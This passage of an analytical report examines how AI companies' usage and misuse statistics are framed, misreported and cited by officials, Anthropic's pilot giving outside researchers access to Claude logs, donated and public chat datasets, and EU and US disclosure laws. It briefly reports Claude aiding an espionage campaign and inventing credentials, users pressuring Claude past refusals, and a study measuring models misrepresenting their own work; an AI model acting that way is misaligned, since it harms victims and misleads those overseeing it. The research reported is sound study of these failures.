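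Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it states on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Chakravorti notes that Delaware law also requires the company to state periodically how it has served those people, and that its disclosures so far describe its efforts more than the results. The requirement gives Anthropic a reason to report harm, one that a purely commercial firm wouldn't have, but leaves it much freedom over what to measure.

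The listing may also change what Anthropic is willing to publish voluntarily. A bad figure on misuse could always drive away customers, and now it can also lower the share price the morning it is published. If Anthropic keeps to its schedule, its enforcement statistics for July to December 2026 will be the first to cover any time after the listing. Outsiders can check whether they still include the numbers of appeals and successful appeals, as earlier editions did.

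## Whether readers and policymakers are misled

The charge that company reports mislead the public combines three claims: that companies frame what they publish, that journalists and other readers repeat that framing, and that officials make different decisions as a result.

The evidence for framing is strong, because readers can often compare a company's headline figure with a less striking one from the same data, such as the 90% and 21% in Google's ATLAS. There is also good evidence that particular articles repeated a company's framing, though a handful of articles can't show how often this happens. The evidence that company reports change officials' decisions is weak. Officials cite these reports, and Congress called a hearing partly because of one, but a citation doesn't show that an official would otherwise have decided differently.

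Journalists can also introduce their own errors. Some accurately repeat a company's framing, while others misreport a figure that the company explained properly.

### The 67% figure

In June 2026, the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph wrote that about 67% of banned Anthropic accounts had used AI to prepare cyberattacks. Jengar (2026) made the same claim in *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* on Blockchain.News, and said Anthropic had banned the accounts for "policy violations" in the year to March 2026.

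For their study, Guru and colleagues selected 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The figure is the share of those accounts whose users had Claude help them write malware.

The headline is therefore wrong whichever group it refers to. All of the 832 accounts had broken Anthropic's rules on cyber misuse, not just 67%. The share among all the accounts Anthropic banned is unknown but probably far lower, because the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and 67% of those would be nearly a million hackers.

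Anthropic had clearly stated that the cases were "just a subset" of its bans. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quoted that statement, and GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) also included it. Jengar mentioned the 832 accounts, but in a way that could leave readers thinking Anthropic had banned only 832 accounts all year.

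Help Net Security's coverage kept one caveat but could still mislead readers, because it repeated Anthropic's unsupported conclusion that more attackers are using AI and left out the researchers' caveat about better detection.

Its headline also overstated what the scores show. Guru and colleagues explain that a score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so someone who wrote working malware can score highly even with no known victim. A high score for a low-skilled user is a reason for concern, but doesn't show that the user successfully carried out an advanced attack.

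### One classification, opposite headlines

The Economic Index's split between augmentation and automation describes how people and Claude divided a task. It doesn't show whether anyone lost a job. Within four months, journalists used it to support both alarming and reassuring claims about employment.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its developer interface (API) involved automation, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai. Some news coverage changed this share of uses into a share of companies. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) gave the figure as three-quarters of the companies working with Claude. In Fortune, Rogelberg (2025) wrote in *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z's worst fears about AI* that 77% of businesses using Claude did so for automation. Futurism and Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests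 AI Has 'Potential' to Displace Workers*, made the same change.

The share of uses that are automated can differ greatly from the share of businesses that mainly automate. Suppose ten businesses send Claude 1,000 requests in total. One sends 730, all automated. The other nine send 30 each and automate about 40 of their combined 270. Automation makes up 77% of use, but only one business in ten mainly automates.

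These articles also drew conclusions about jobs from data about tasks. Shibu described AI as a "catalyst for replacing jobs". Rogelberg's headline presented Anthropic's data as confirming young people's fears, although the article quotes Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, as saying that the report wasn't meant to draw conclusions about AI's future effect on the labour market. The article's evidence about jobs came from a Stanford study, which found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

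Anthropic gave a more ordinary explanation for the 77%, saying it "reflects the programmatic nature of API usage". A business might write software that sends Claude an invoice and stores the answer, without anyone discussing it with Claude. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic added that it can analyse API traffic only as single requests and replies. If someone went back and forth with Claude through another company's app, most of that collaboration would be hard to see.

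Anthropic itself also linked automation to jobs, however. Shibu quotes its report as warning that automation could "bring disruption in labor markets", and McCrory told Rogelberg that some effects on the labour market were likely. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) correctly described the 77% as a share of companies' usage, but presented it as adding to the risk that AI will "upend livelihoods".

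The January 2026 edition produced the opposite story, as augmentation had moved back ahead of automation on Claude.ai, by 52% to 45%. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) opened by saying that AI was "mostly helping" people do their jobs, not putting them out of work.

Axios described the 52% as a share of work on Claude's site, but it is the share of all conversations there that were augmented, and only 46% of all conversations were for work. The augmented share of work conversations could be anywhere from 0% to 100% based on these two percentages alone, because all the augmented conversations could have been among the 54% that weren't for work, or every work conversation could have been augmented.

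The article also left out the API, which is used more heavily for work. Anthropic classed about three-quarters of API interactions as automation and 74% as work. A journalist could have used those figures from the same report to write another alarming headline.

Even an accurate figure for work wouldn't have supported either claim about jobs. If three paralegals draft contracts with Claude's help and do the work of four, their firm may not replace a fourth who retires. Every conversation would count as augmentation, but the firm would have one fewer paralegal. A shop owner who has Claude translate product labels is automating a task, but nobody loses work if the owner would never have paid a translator.

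Anthropic made a similar point about its data. When a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, it is unclear whether the teacher spends any less time lecturing.

Axios and Euronews (2026) both repeated another figure from the same edition, that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Neither article mentioned that Anthropic had reached the 49% by pooling data from several editions. Euronews called the rise a 13 per cent increase, but it was 13 percentage points, or about 36%.

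The figure is also a poor guide to which jobs AI affects most. Anthropic found Claude in use for only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, or 22%, which is just under the threshold of a quarter, so they would not be among the 49%. But one of those tasks, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their time, and Claude does it well.

### Citations in policy documents

Company data has reached Congress, the White House and the Federal Reserve. The House Homeland Security Committee cited Anthropic's espionage report in its November 2025 letter asking the company to testify. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, used Claude data to compare countries. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cited the first Economic Index in his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market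 and the Economy?* (2026).

| Document | What it cited | Conclusion it supported | What happened to the caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Homeland Security Committee, letter, November 2025 | Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign | Congress should hear from Anthropic about how foreign states could misuse AI and cloud services | Mostly kept, including Claude's invented credentials; no mention that outsiders couldn't check the account |
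| White House, report chapter, April 2026 | Israel and Singapore's lead in Claude use per person | AI use is spread more widely across countries than computing power | Names Claude, but doesn't discuss the limits of one company's data |
| Barr, speech, February 2026 | The first Economic Index, in a footnote | AI can, or may soon, do many economically valuable tasks | Lost, because the footnote describes a different method |

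The committee's letter is the clearest case of a company report prompting official action. It relies heavily on Anthropic's account. Eleven of its 12 footnotes appear to refer to Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article.

In its letter, the House Homeland Security Committee attributed the main findings to Anthropic and specified that the 80 to 90% figure referred to tactical work. But it later adopted Anthropic's favourable picture of its own vigilance without attribution, writing that the case showed what attackers can do even when AI providers "maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse".

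The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement was more restrained than the letter sent the same day. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous" in its full title, while the letter repeated Anthropic's conclusion that the attack had run largely without human intervention.

None of this shows that the committee was wrong to act. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and the committee invited witnesses from two other companies, so it might have held the hearing anyway. A hearing also lets lawmakers question a company about its claims.

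The White House chapter says that AI use is "more broadly distributed" than computing power, about three-quarters of which is in the United States, and points to Israel and Singapore. But high use per person in two small, rich countries doesn't show that use is widespread. Anthropic's next edition reported that a small number of countries accounted for an outsized share of Claude use.

The chapter has other evidence for its claim, including a figure from the web analytics firm Similarweb that puts the United States at 19% of ChatGPT traffic. It also notes that richer countries use AI more, but does not present this as a caveat to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic had included that caveat about its ranking, estimating that 1% higher income per person goes with about 0.7% higher Claude use relative to the working-age population.

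Barr makes a different mistake in a footnote, which says that researchers typically compare descriptions of job tasks with assumptions about what AI could do, and lists the paper by Handa and colleagues as an example. That paper instead measured what people had asked Claude to do. The error does little harm because nothing else in the speech depends on the paper.

Company data can also reach officials indirectly. Both Barr and the White House cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. The employment figures came from the payroll company ADP, but Anthropic notes that the economists also used its distinction between automation and augmentation. An official who reads the study's conclusions may not realise that some of the analysis depends on how Claude labelled conversations.

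### Experiments on framing

Wording can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would certainly save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the respondents, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Told that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, only 22% chose it.

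An experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) bears more directly on the choice between percentages and counts. They asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and 41% refused to discharge the patient. Others read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, and 21% refused. The risk was the same in both versions, but the count made it easier to picture violent people.

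This suggests that OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania might worry readers more when written as seven users in 10,000 than as 0.07%. A bare count of 560,000 people leaves out the total number of users altogether, and the experiment with clinicians didn't test counts like that.

These experiments also held the facts constant, but someone who reads only about recipes in a usage study learns different facts from someone who reads only about Russian spies in a threat report. The 50-point gap in the disease experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how far apart their opinions of AI would be.

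*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a related experiment on attitudes to AI, in which people compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating it. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated their support for both.

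This design measures which kind of regulation people want. To measure the effect of framing, researchers would need to keep the proposal the same and vary what people read beforehand, for example by giving one group a usage study and another a threat report.

Surveys give some reason to doubt that reading about AI directly changes people's views on policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules, but this interest and searching did not translate directly into support for regulation. The finding is a correlation among people who chose what to read, so it can't show how a particular report would affect them.

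*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a representative 2023 survey of Americans to establish a baseline for perceived AI risks, trust in the industry and support for regulation. Asking such questions just before and just after a widely covered threat report would give better evidence of whether these reports change opinion.

### Official statistics and sceptical readers

Company reports probably mislead people less than critics fear, because readers know that companies have something to sell and because officials have other sources of information.

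Some of the coverage was sceptical. Axios said that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, and many security researchers doubted the 2025 espionage report as soon as it came out. But readers can't work out which way to adjust a figure such as the automation share just from knowing that a company has an interest, because either a high or a low figure could suit Anthropic.

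Barr's speech is the best example of an official using other sources. Barr cited a Census Bureau survey in which 17% of businesses reported using AI in December 2025, as did about 30% of those with more than 250 employees. For employment, Barr used payroll data and a New York Fed survey. Barr concluded that the evidence so far fits gradual adoption better than mass unemployment, without relying on Anthropic's figures for augmentation or automation.

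The New York Fed's survey can also be used to check Anthropic's research. According to Barr, some firms using AI reported a limited number of layoffs and plans to hire less, while a much larger share planned to retrain their staff. Over a year later, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reported on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude about how their businesses were adapting. The interviewees also described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

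The two sources cover different firms at different times, and companies that use Claude aren't typical employers. Still, they agree on a finding that Anthropic has little commercial reason to invent. The finding also shows that when a firm stops hiring graduates, young people have a harder time finding a first job even though none of the firm's staff have been put out of work, which both sets of headlines missed.

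Official statistics depend on wording too. The White House put business use of AI at about 10% in September 2025, three months before Barr's 17%, and both figures come from the Census Bureau. The lower figure counts firms that used AI to produce goods and services, while the higher one counts firms that used it in any business function, so some of the apparent growth may come from the broader definition.

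Other surveys give much higher figures. The same White House chapter reports that 78% of organisations used AI in 2024 and that 45% of businesses now pay for an AI subscription. An official who wanted AI to look rare or nearly universal could find a figure to support either view in this chapter, without using any AI company's logs.

Official surveys are most useful for checking companies' claims about work. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, so its survey doesn't measure how often people at home ask a chatbot to write erotic stories or abusive messages. Scepticism doesn't help much with these uses either, because readers can't adjust a figure that no company has published.

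## Letting outsiders study the data

A company can let outsiders produce figures that no company has published. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups use Claude's usage logs to study their own questions. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The claim depends on the word "independent". *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had already analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users, but its primary authors were OpenAI employees.

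### How the pilot worked

Anthropic chose the groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with an unfinished system. That is a sensible way to test something new, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a researcher it didn't know, or one who had criticised the company.

Work began in February 2026. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped word them so the Insights tool could run them. The groups tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers, and could then revise the questions once more. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. The company then ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May, taken from Claude.ai for Stanford and Oxford and from the coding tool Claude Code for METR. The researchers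 received cluster descriptions and counts, but not the Claude.ai or Claude Code conversations themselves.

All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API. For Claude Code, it also left out people who had not agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. The three studies therefore can't describe how large businesses use Claude, or how people use the products other companies built on it.

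Under its agreement with each group, Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Two of these grounds could be interpreted broadly. "Confidential information" might cover something as basic as the number of conversations Claude handles in a week, and a company could use a review for accuracy to dispute a conclusion. The corrections Anthropic reports requesting concerned only how the groups had described Insights.

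Freedom to publish is less useful if the company controls what data the researchers receive. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say on which data to share, and the company also checked each proposal for legal risk. It says it didn't steer the groups based on whether the findings would make it look good, but a study of bad answers to suicidal users would carry far more legal risk than a study of politeness. None of the three groups set out to measure misuse, so the pilot didn't test how Anthropic would handle a proposal to do so.

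The process was also slow and took a lot of staff time. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and the groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and submit a first write-up. Anthropic published its account in August, six months after the work began.

Anthropic's researchers usually rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. Outsiders couldn't do that, because each attempt would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations. People on WildChat chat more casually and write more fiction. Anthropic responded with advice on how to read the results, and is still looking for a better way to let outsiders develop their questions.

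### The privacy test

Anthropic gave the clusters it planned to publish to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more on offer, to try to identify a user or cause another privacy harm on Anthropic's list. The list covers harms to individuals, organisations and small groups, such as a local congregation.

The testers couldn't identify anyone. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some phrases peculiar to that project's software. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. Two weeks of failed attempts by a capable team is decent evidence that the data are safe for now, but weaker evidence that they will stay safe, because better models may make such matching easier. By then, Anthropic won't be able to take back files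 that people have downloaded.

Anthropic plans to respond by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a cluster. This will protect privacy, but it will also hide more of the rare uses that researchers studying harm would look for. If the minimum rose from 50 users to 500, for example, a practice shared by 300 people in the sample would either disappear from the results or merge into a broader cluster.

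Anthropic's rule that an unflattering finding is not a privacy harm would be worth copying. The rule's example is a large cluster of people asking how to cheat on their partners. A company that follows this rule can't cite privacy to withhold a total that is merely embarrassing.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic redacted or removed a small part of each group's results.

| Group | Share of clusters affected | Share of conversations in those clusters |
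|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages cover only open-ended questions. Oxford's share of clusters also leaves out the question that Anthropic removed for suspected bad wording, so Oxford lost more than the table shows. In Stanford's data, the affected clusters held more than twice as many conversations as the average cluster, so they weren't all small.

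Stanford and Anthropic describe the redactions differently. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that Anthropic filtered out "fewer than 5% of conversations that did not comply" with its usage policies. Most readers will take this to mean that Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its rules, and that these made up less than 5% of the sample. But Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of results describing misuse and withheld only those that described how people got around its safeguards. Stanford's sentence could also mean that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of the rule-breaking conversations. That reading is less natural, but it would fit Anthropic's account better.

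The paper's figures fit Anthropic's version better. The paper lists 249,834 conversations as the full sample, and several questions have an answer for every one of them. If Anthropic had deleted 4.28% of the conversations beforehand, it would have had to start with about 261,000, but it describes the sample as roughly 250,000. The results still contain bad behaviour. One cluster describes users who applied emotional and social pressure to get past Claude's refusals, and Shao and colleagues attribute 0.6% of the conversations with friction, or about 750, to adversarial users.

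Anthropic therefore probably edited or removed descriptions of clusters but left the conversations in the overall counts. It has published the files the groups received, so other researchers can check.

The difference matters greatly for measuring misuse. Suppose 1,000 of 250,000 conversations break the rules, and 200 of those involve tricks for getting around safeguards. If the company deletes all 1,000, an outsider will find no misuse, however good the method. If it withholds only the 200, the outsider will find 800 and report 0.32% instead of 0.4%, but will know which kind of misuse is missing.

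Under either reading, 4.28% is not the share of Claude conversations that break the rules. Many of the conversations in the affected clusters may not break any rules, and some of the redactions may have had nothing to do with misuse, since Anthropic also reviewed the clusters for privacy and quality.

Stanford's main findings barely depend on this. Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. Even if Anthropic had deleted another 4.28% of the sample, and all of those conversations had contained friction, the true figure would be only 51.9%.

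### What the Stanford group found

Shao and colleagues had Claude judge how much was at stake in the work people brought to it, based on whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it might do. Of the conversations that involved a task, 44% were consequential, such as a delicate email to a client, and 12% were high-stakes, such as a contract with legal liability. People put more effort into higher-stakes work. Between trivial and high-stakes tasks, the average conversation length rose from 6.5 to 12.4 turns, and the share of people who used Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

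Anthropic's summary wrongly says that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks. The 56% behind that claim excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate. The share of all conversations is about 37%, so the company overstated the outsiders' result by half. Shao and colleagues make a similar error in their abstract, which says that Claude actively teaches in 67% of conversations. That figure covers only conversations in which the user was trying to learn something, and the share of the whole sample is about 47%.

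They also found that people led the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with minimal input in 18%. In the November 2025 data for the Economic Index, Anthropic had classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation. The months and definitions differ, but letting outsiders choose the categories didn't produce a more alarming number. The 72% is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because Claude was told to choose "human leads" if the AI needed human input to complete the task. Most requests in a chat window need such input, whoever is in charge.

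Friction included anything that slowed the user down, such as a false answer or a request for clarification. Claude alone caused 38.6% of it, users alone caused 19.4%, and both contributed to the rest. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Claude judged that 81.5% of the conversations in which users challenged its reasoning ended productively, an especially high share.

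All these figures depend on labels that the researchers could hardly test. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with a Claude model's. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the questions until all ten matched. A model that was right only 74% of the time would still get a perfect score on ten fresh conversations about one time in 20, and a perfect score on the ten used to tune the questions is even weaker evidence. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate the labels on Claude's own conversations, because they weren't allowed to read any.

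### The two unfinished studies

By early December 2026, neither Oxford nor METR appeared to have published its full study, and Anthropic's page still listed both as unfinished. A few months is not long for academic work, so the delay doesn't suggest that Anthropic blocked anything. So far, the early results are available only in Anthropic's summary.

The Oxford group found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. A cheerful user may also bring out a warmer Claude, so these patterns don't show which caused which.

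METR is estimating how much time coding tools save by dividing the time a task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. It has Claude guess the time without AI. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR had transcripts from only seven of its own staff. The pilot gave it a sample of about 250,000 conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model.

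Early results suggest that newer models save more time, and that Claude's guesses of task times correlate with how long developers took in an earlier study. But a correlation can be perfect even if every guess is twice the true time, which would also double the estimated savings. The comparison between old and new models would still hold if Claude made the same error for both.

### Donated conversations

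In 2024, CDT suggested that companies could run queries on researchers' behalf, much as Anthropic later did. It also proposed that users donate their own conversations, which would require less of the companies. CDT wanted companies to make donating easy, for example with an option to share data with researchers, and it wanted lawmakers to protect researchers whose tools collect conversations with the user's permission but not the company's.

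Several teams have since shown that donation works. The participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their right under European data protection law to obtain their chat histories, so the researchers didn't need OpenAI's approval. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers built a browser extension that let people export their conversations from Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 237 people donated theirs.

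The main advantage of donation is that researchers can read what the chatbot wrote. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses donations from the same project to study whether ChatGPT's answers on health were safe, which researchers couldn't determine from cluster descriptions alone.

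The main weakness is that donors aren't typical. In the project behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of the 2,884 eligible people on the research site Prolific, about 27%, finished the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. All were already regular ChatGPT users.

*The Rise of AI Companions* reports that people who confided more in the chatbot were more likely to donate their conversations, while those with higher wellbeing were less likely. A study of donated conversations could therefore overstate, rather than understate, how much people confide in chatbots. The researchers could measure this bias and adjust for it because they had also surveyed the people who didn't donate.

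CDT expected donation to raise few privacy concerns because people choose to take part, but researchers who have handled the data are more cautious. The four-country study *How People Use ChatGPT* warns that several years of someone's life events, together with their age, gender and country, can identify them even after software has removed the names. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies this kind of risk using donations from the same four countries. Donors also write about relatives and colleagues who haven't agreed to the donation.

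For these reasons, the four-country researchers won't publish the conversations. Academics can apply for access to some of them under an agreement that forbids re-identification and commercial use. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that a sceptic who wants to check the labels will need permission from the researchers themselves.

Companies that pay people for their data offer the same thing on a larger scale. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), Wang, Bilal and Zaman used conversations that 2,626 Americans had sold through a firm called Measure Protocol. The conversations contain more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. They cover both ChatGPT and Gemini, which no single company's usage study does, but Gemini supplied only about 3,000 of the roughly 84,600 conversations about health and finance that the researchers analysed.

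### Public datasets

Anyone can study a public dataset without permission, but the best-known ones are old and their users are unusual. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how much this matters for estimating how often a model misbehaves. They did the work at OpenAI, so they could compare the public WildChat dataset with private ChatGPT data.

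Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. Another model checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, such as producing forbidden sexual content or misrepresenting how much work the replying model had done. The researchers then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated from around 200,000 or more conversations per model.

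The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. The error grew to a factor of 4.0 when the checking model couldn't see the other models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. About 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. So if a researcher using WildChat finds a failure in 0.1% of replies, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%.

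Sheahan and Carroll call the results surprisingly accurate, which is fair given that the real rates ranged from very rare to fairly common and the conversations were two to three years out of date. An outsider could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but not whether one had doubled since the last model.

For failures linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other failures. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages. It is also a serious limitation, because much of the harm described in recent threat reports came from agents.

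The test also measured how models respond, not what people ask for, so it is not evidence that erotic stories or homework make up the same share of conversations in WildChat as in ChatGPT. In the pilot, Anthropic found that questions tuned on WildChat did not work as intended on Claude's conversations, which suggests caution about assuming the shares match.

Anyone can give the prompts in a public dataset to models from different companies, which is harder to do with private logs. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers. They used an OpenAI model as the judge and acknowledge that it might favour OpenAI's models. Another team could repeat the comparison with a different judge, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it with ChatGPT's private data. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check newer public datasets against their own logs in the same way. Outsiders would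 then know how far to trust the data, and no private conversations would be revealed.

### Access required by law

All these routes depend on the goodwill of companies or users. Laws can reduce that dependence. The European Union already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to certain data, and CDT noted in 2024 that lawmakers could require AI companies to share chat logs too.

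A legal right of access would stop companies from choosing only researchers they like, but it would create the greatest privacy risk if it extended to the conversations themselves. Unlike people who donate their chat histories, most people whose conversations are in a company's logs haven't agreed to let researchers study them. CDT doubted that technical safeguards would always reduce the risk enough to justify direct access. It also warned that a competitor who got hold of the logs could use a model's answers to build a cheaper copy.

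| Route | Who sets the question | Who sees the conversations | Who can withhold results | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Outside researchers, within what Insights can answer | Claude, but no researcher | Anthropic, on four grounds | Low, because only totals and descriptions leave the company |
| Donated conversations | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, and any firm that supplies the data | High for donors and for people they mention |
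| Public datasets | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody, after release | Permanent exposure for those who shared |
| Access required by law | Researchers, usually with official approval | Depends on the law | Companies may object, and officials or courts decide | Potentially the highest, because users haven't volunteered |

Donation is the best of these methods for judging the quality of a chatbot's answers, because someone has to read them. It is nearly useless for measuring misuse, since the samples are small and scammers won't donate the evidence. Researchers need the companies' own logs for that. A system like Anthropic's could support this work with little risk to privacy, if researchers could ask directly whether a conversation broke the rules and publish the answer.

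Anthropic hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the programme, and has invited interested researchers to fill in a form. It could end the programme at any time. A legal requirement would be harder to drop and would cover companies that would never have volunteered.

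## What a balanced disclosure standard would contain

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not require companies to publish comparable figures on ordinary use and misuse of their chatbots. Most of these laws concern rare disasters, and many of the reports they require go only to officials.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but not of how people use the models. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also report serious incidents, such as a death, to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, summarised in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*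 (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), providers must monitor the systems after release, keep logs and report serious incidents. The Act therefore requires no figures on ordinary use, and covers misuse only when it does serious harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closer. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing ChatGPT's risks, including those to minors, users' wellbeing, elections and public security. It will also face independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data on these risks, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*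 (2026).

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Ordinary chat doesn't always search the web, and the Commission hasn't designated it separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, as a "related system". If regulators disagree, the rules could cover a question about chest pain when ChatGPT looks up the answer online, but not when it answers without searching.

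Even on the broader reading, the DSA is about risks, so a researcher could request data on how ChatGPT answers questions about voting but would have no obvious right to data on requests for recipes.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use, but it need not describe how people actually use the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

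Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from public records requests. The threshold is also very high, and Grok's millions of sexualised images meet no part of it. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

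SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has no such rule for statements about how people use a model, though general laws against deceptive advertising may apply.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies much of SB 53. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and like SB 53 it keeps the reports out of public records. From 2028, a state office will produce a yearly report with anonymised totals.

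Of these laws, only the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers companion chatbots, requires a regular public count of something in users' conversations. Its definition includes chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may also apply to general ones such as ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must report annually how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will post the figures online.

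The report will give the number of referrals but not the number of users, so readers won't be able to compare chatbots of different sizes. An operator can't add its number of users, because the law says that the report "shall include only the information listed". A chatbot that misses signs of distress will make fewer referrals, so it may look safer.

An earlier version of California's law would have led to more informative disclosures. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo regular outside audits. New York's law also lost its audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

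| Law | Ordinary use | Misuse | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Only serious incidents | A summary of training data, but not of use |
| EU Digital Services Act | Only where it bears on a risk | Yes, for ChatGPT's search function; chat is uncertain | Transparency reports, and whatever approved researchers publish |
| California SB 53 | No; intended uses only | Only catastrophic cases | A report with each new model |
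| California SB 243 | No | No; it covers users in distress | A yearly count of crisis referrals |
| New York RAISE Act | No; intended uses only | Only catastrophic cases | A report with each new model |

### Proposals for wider disclosure

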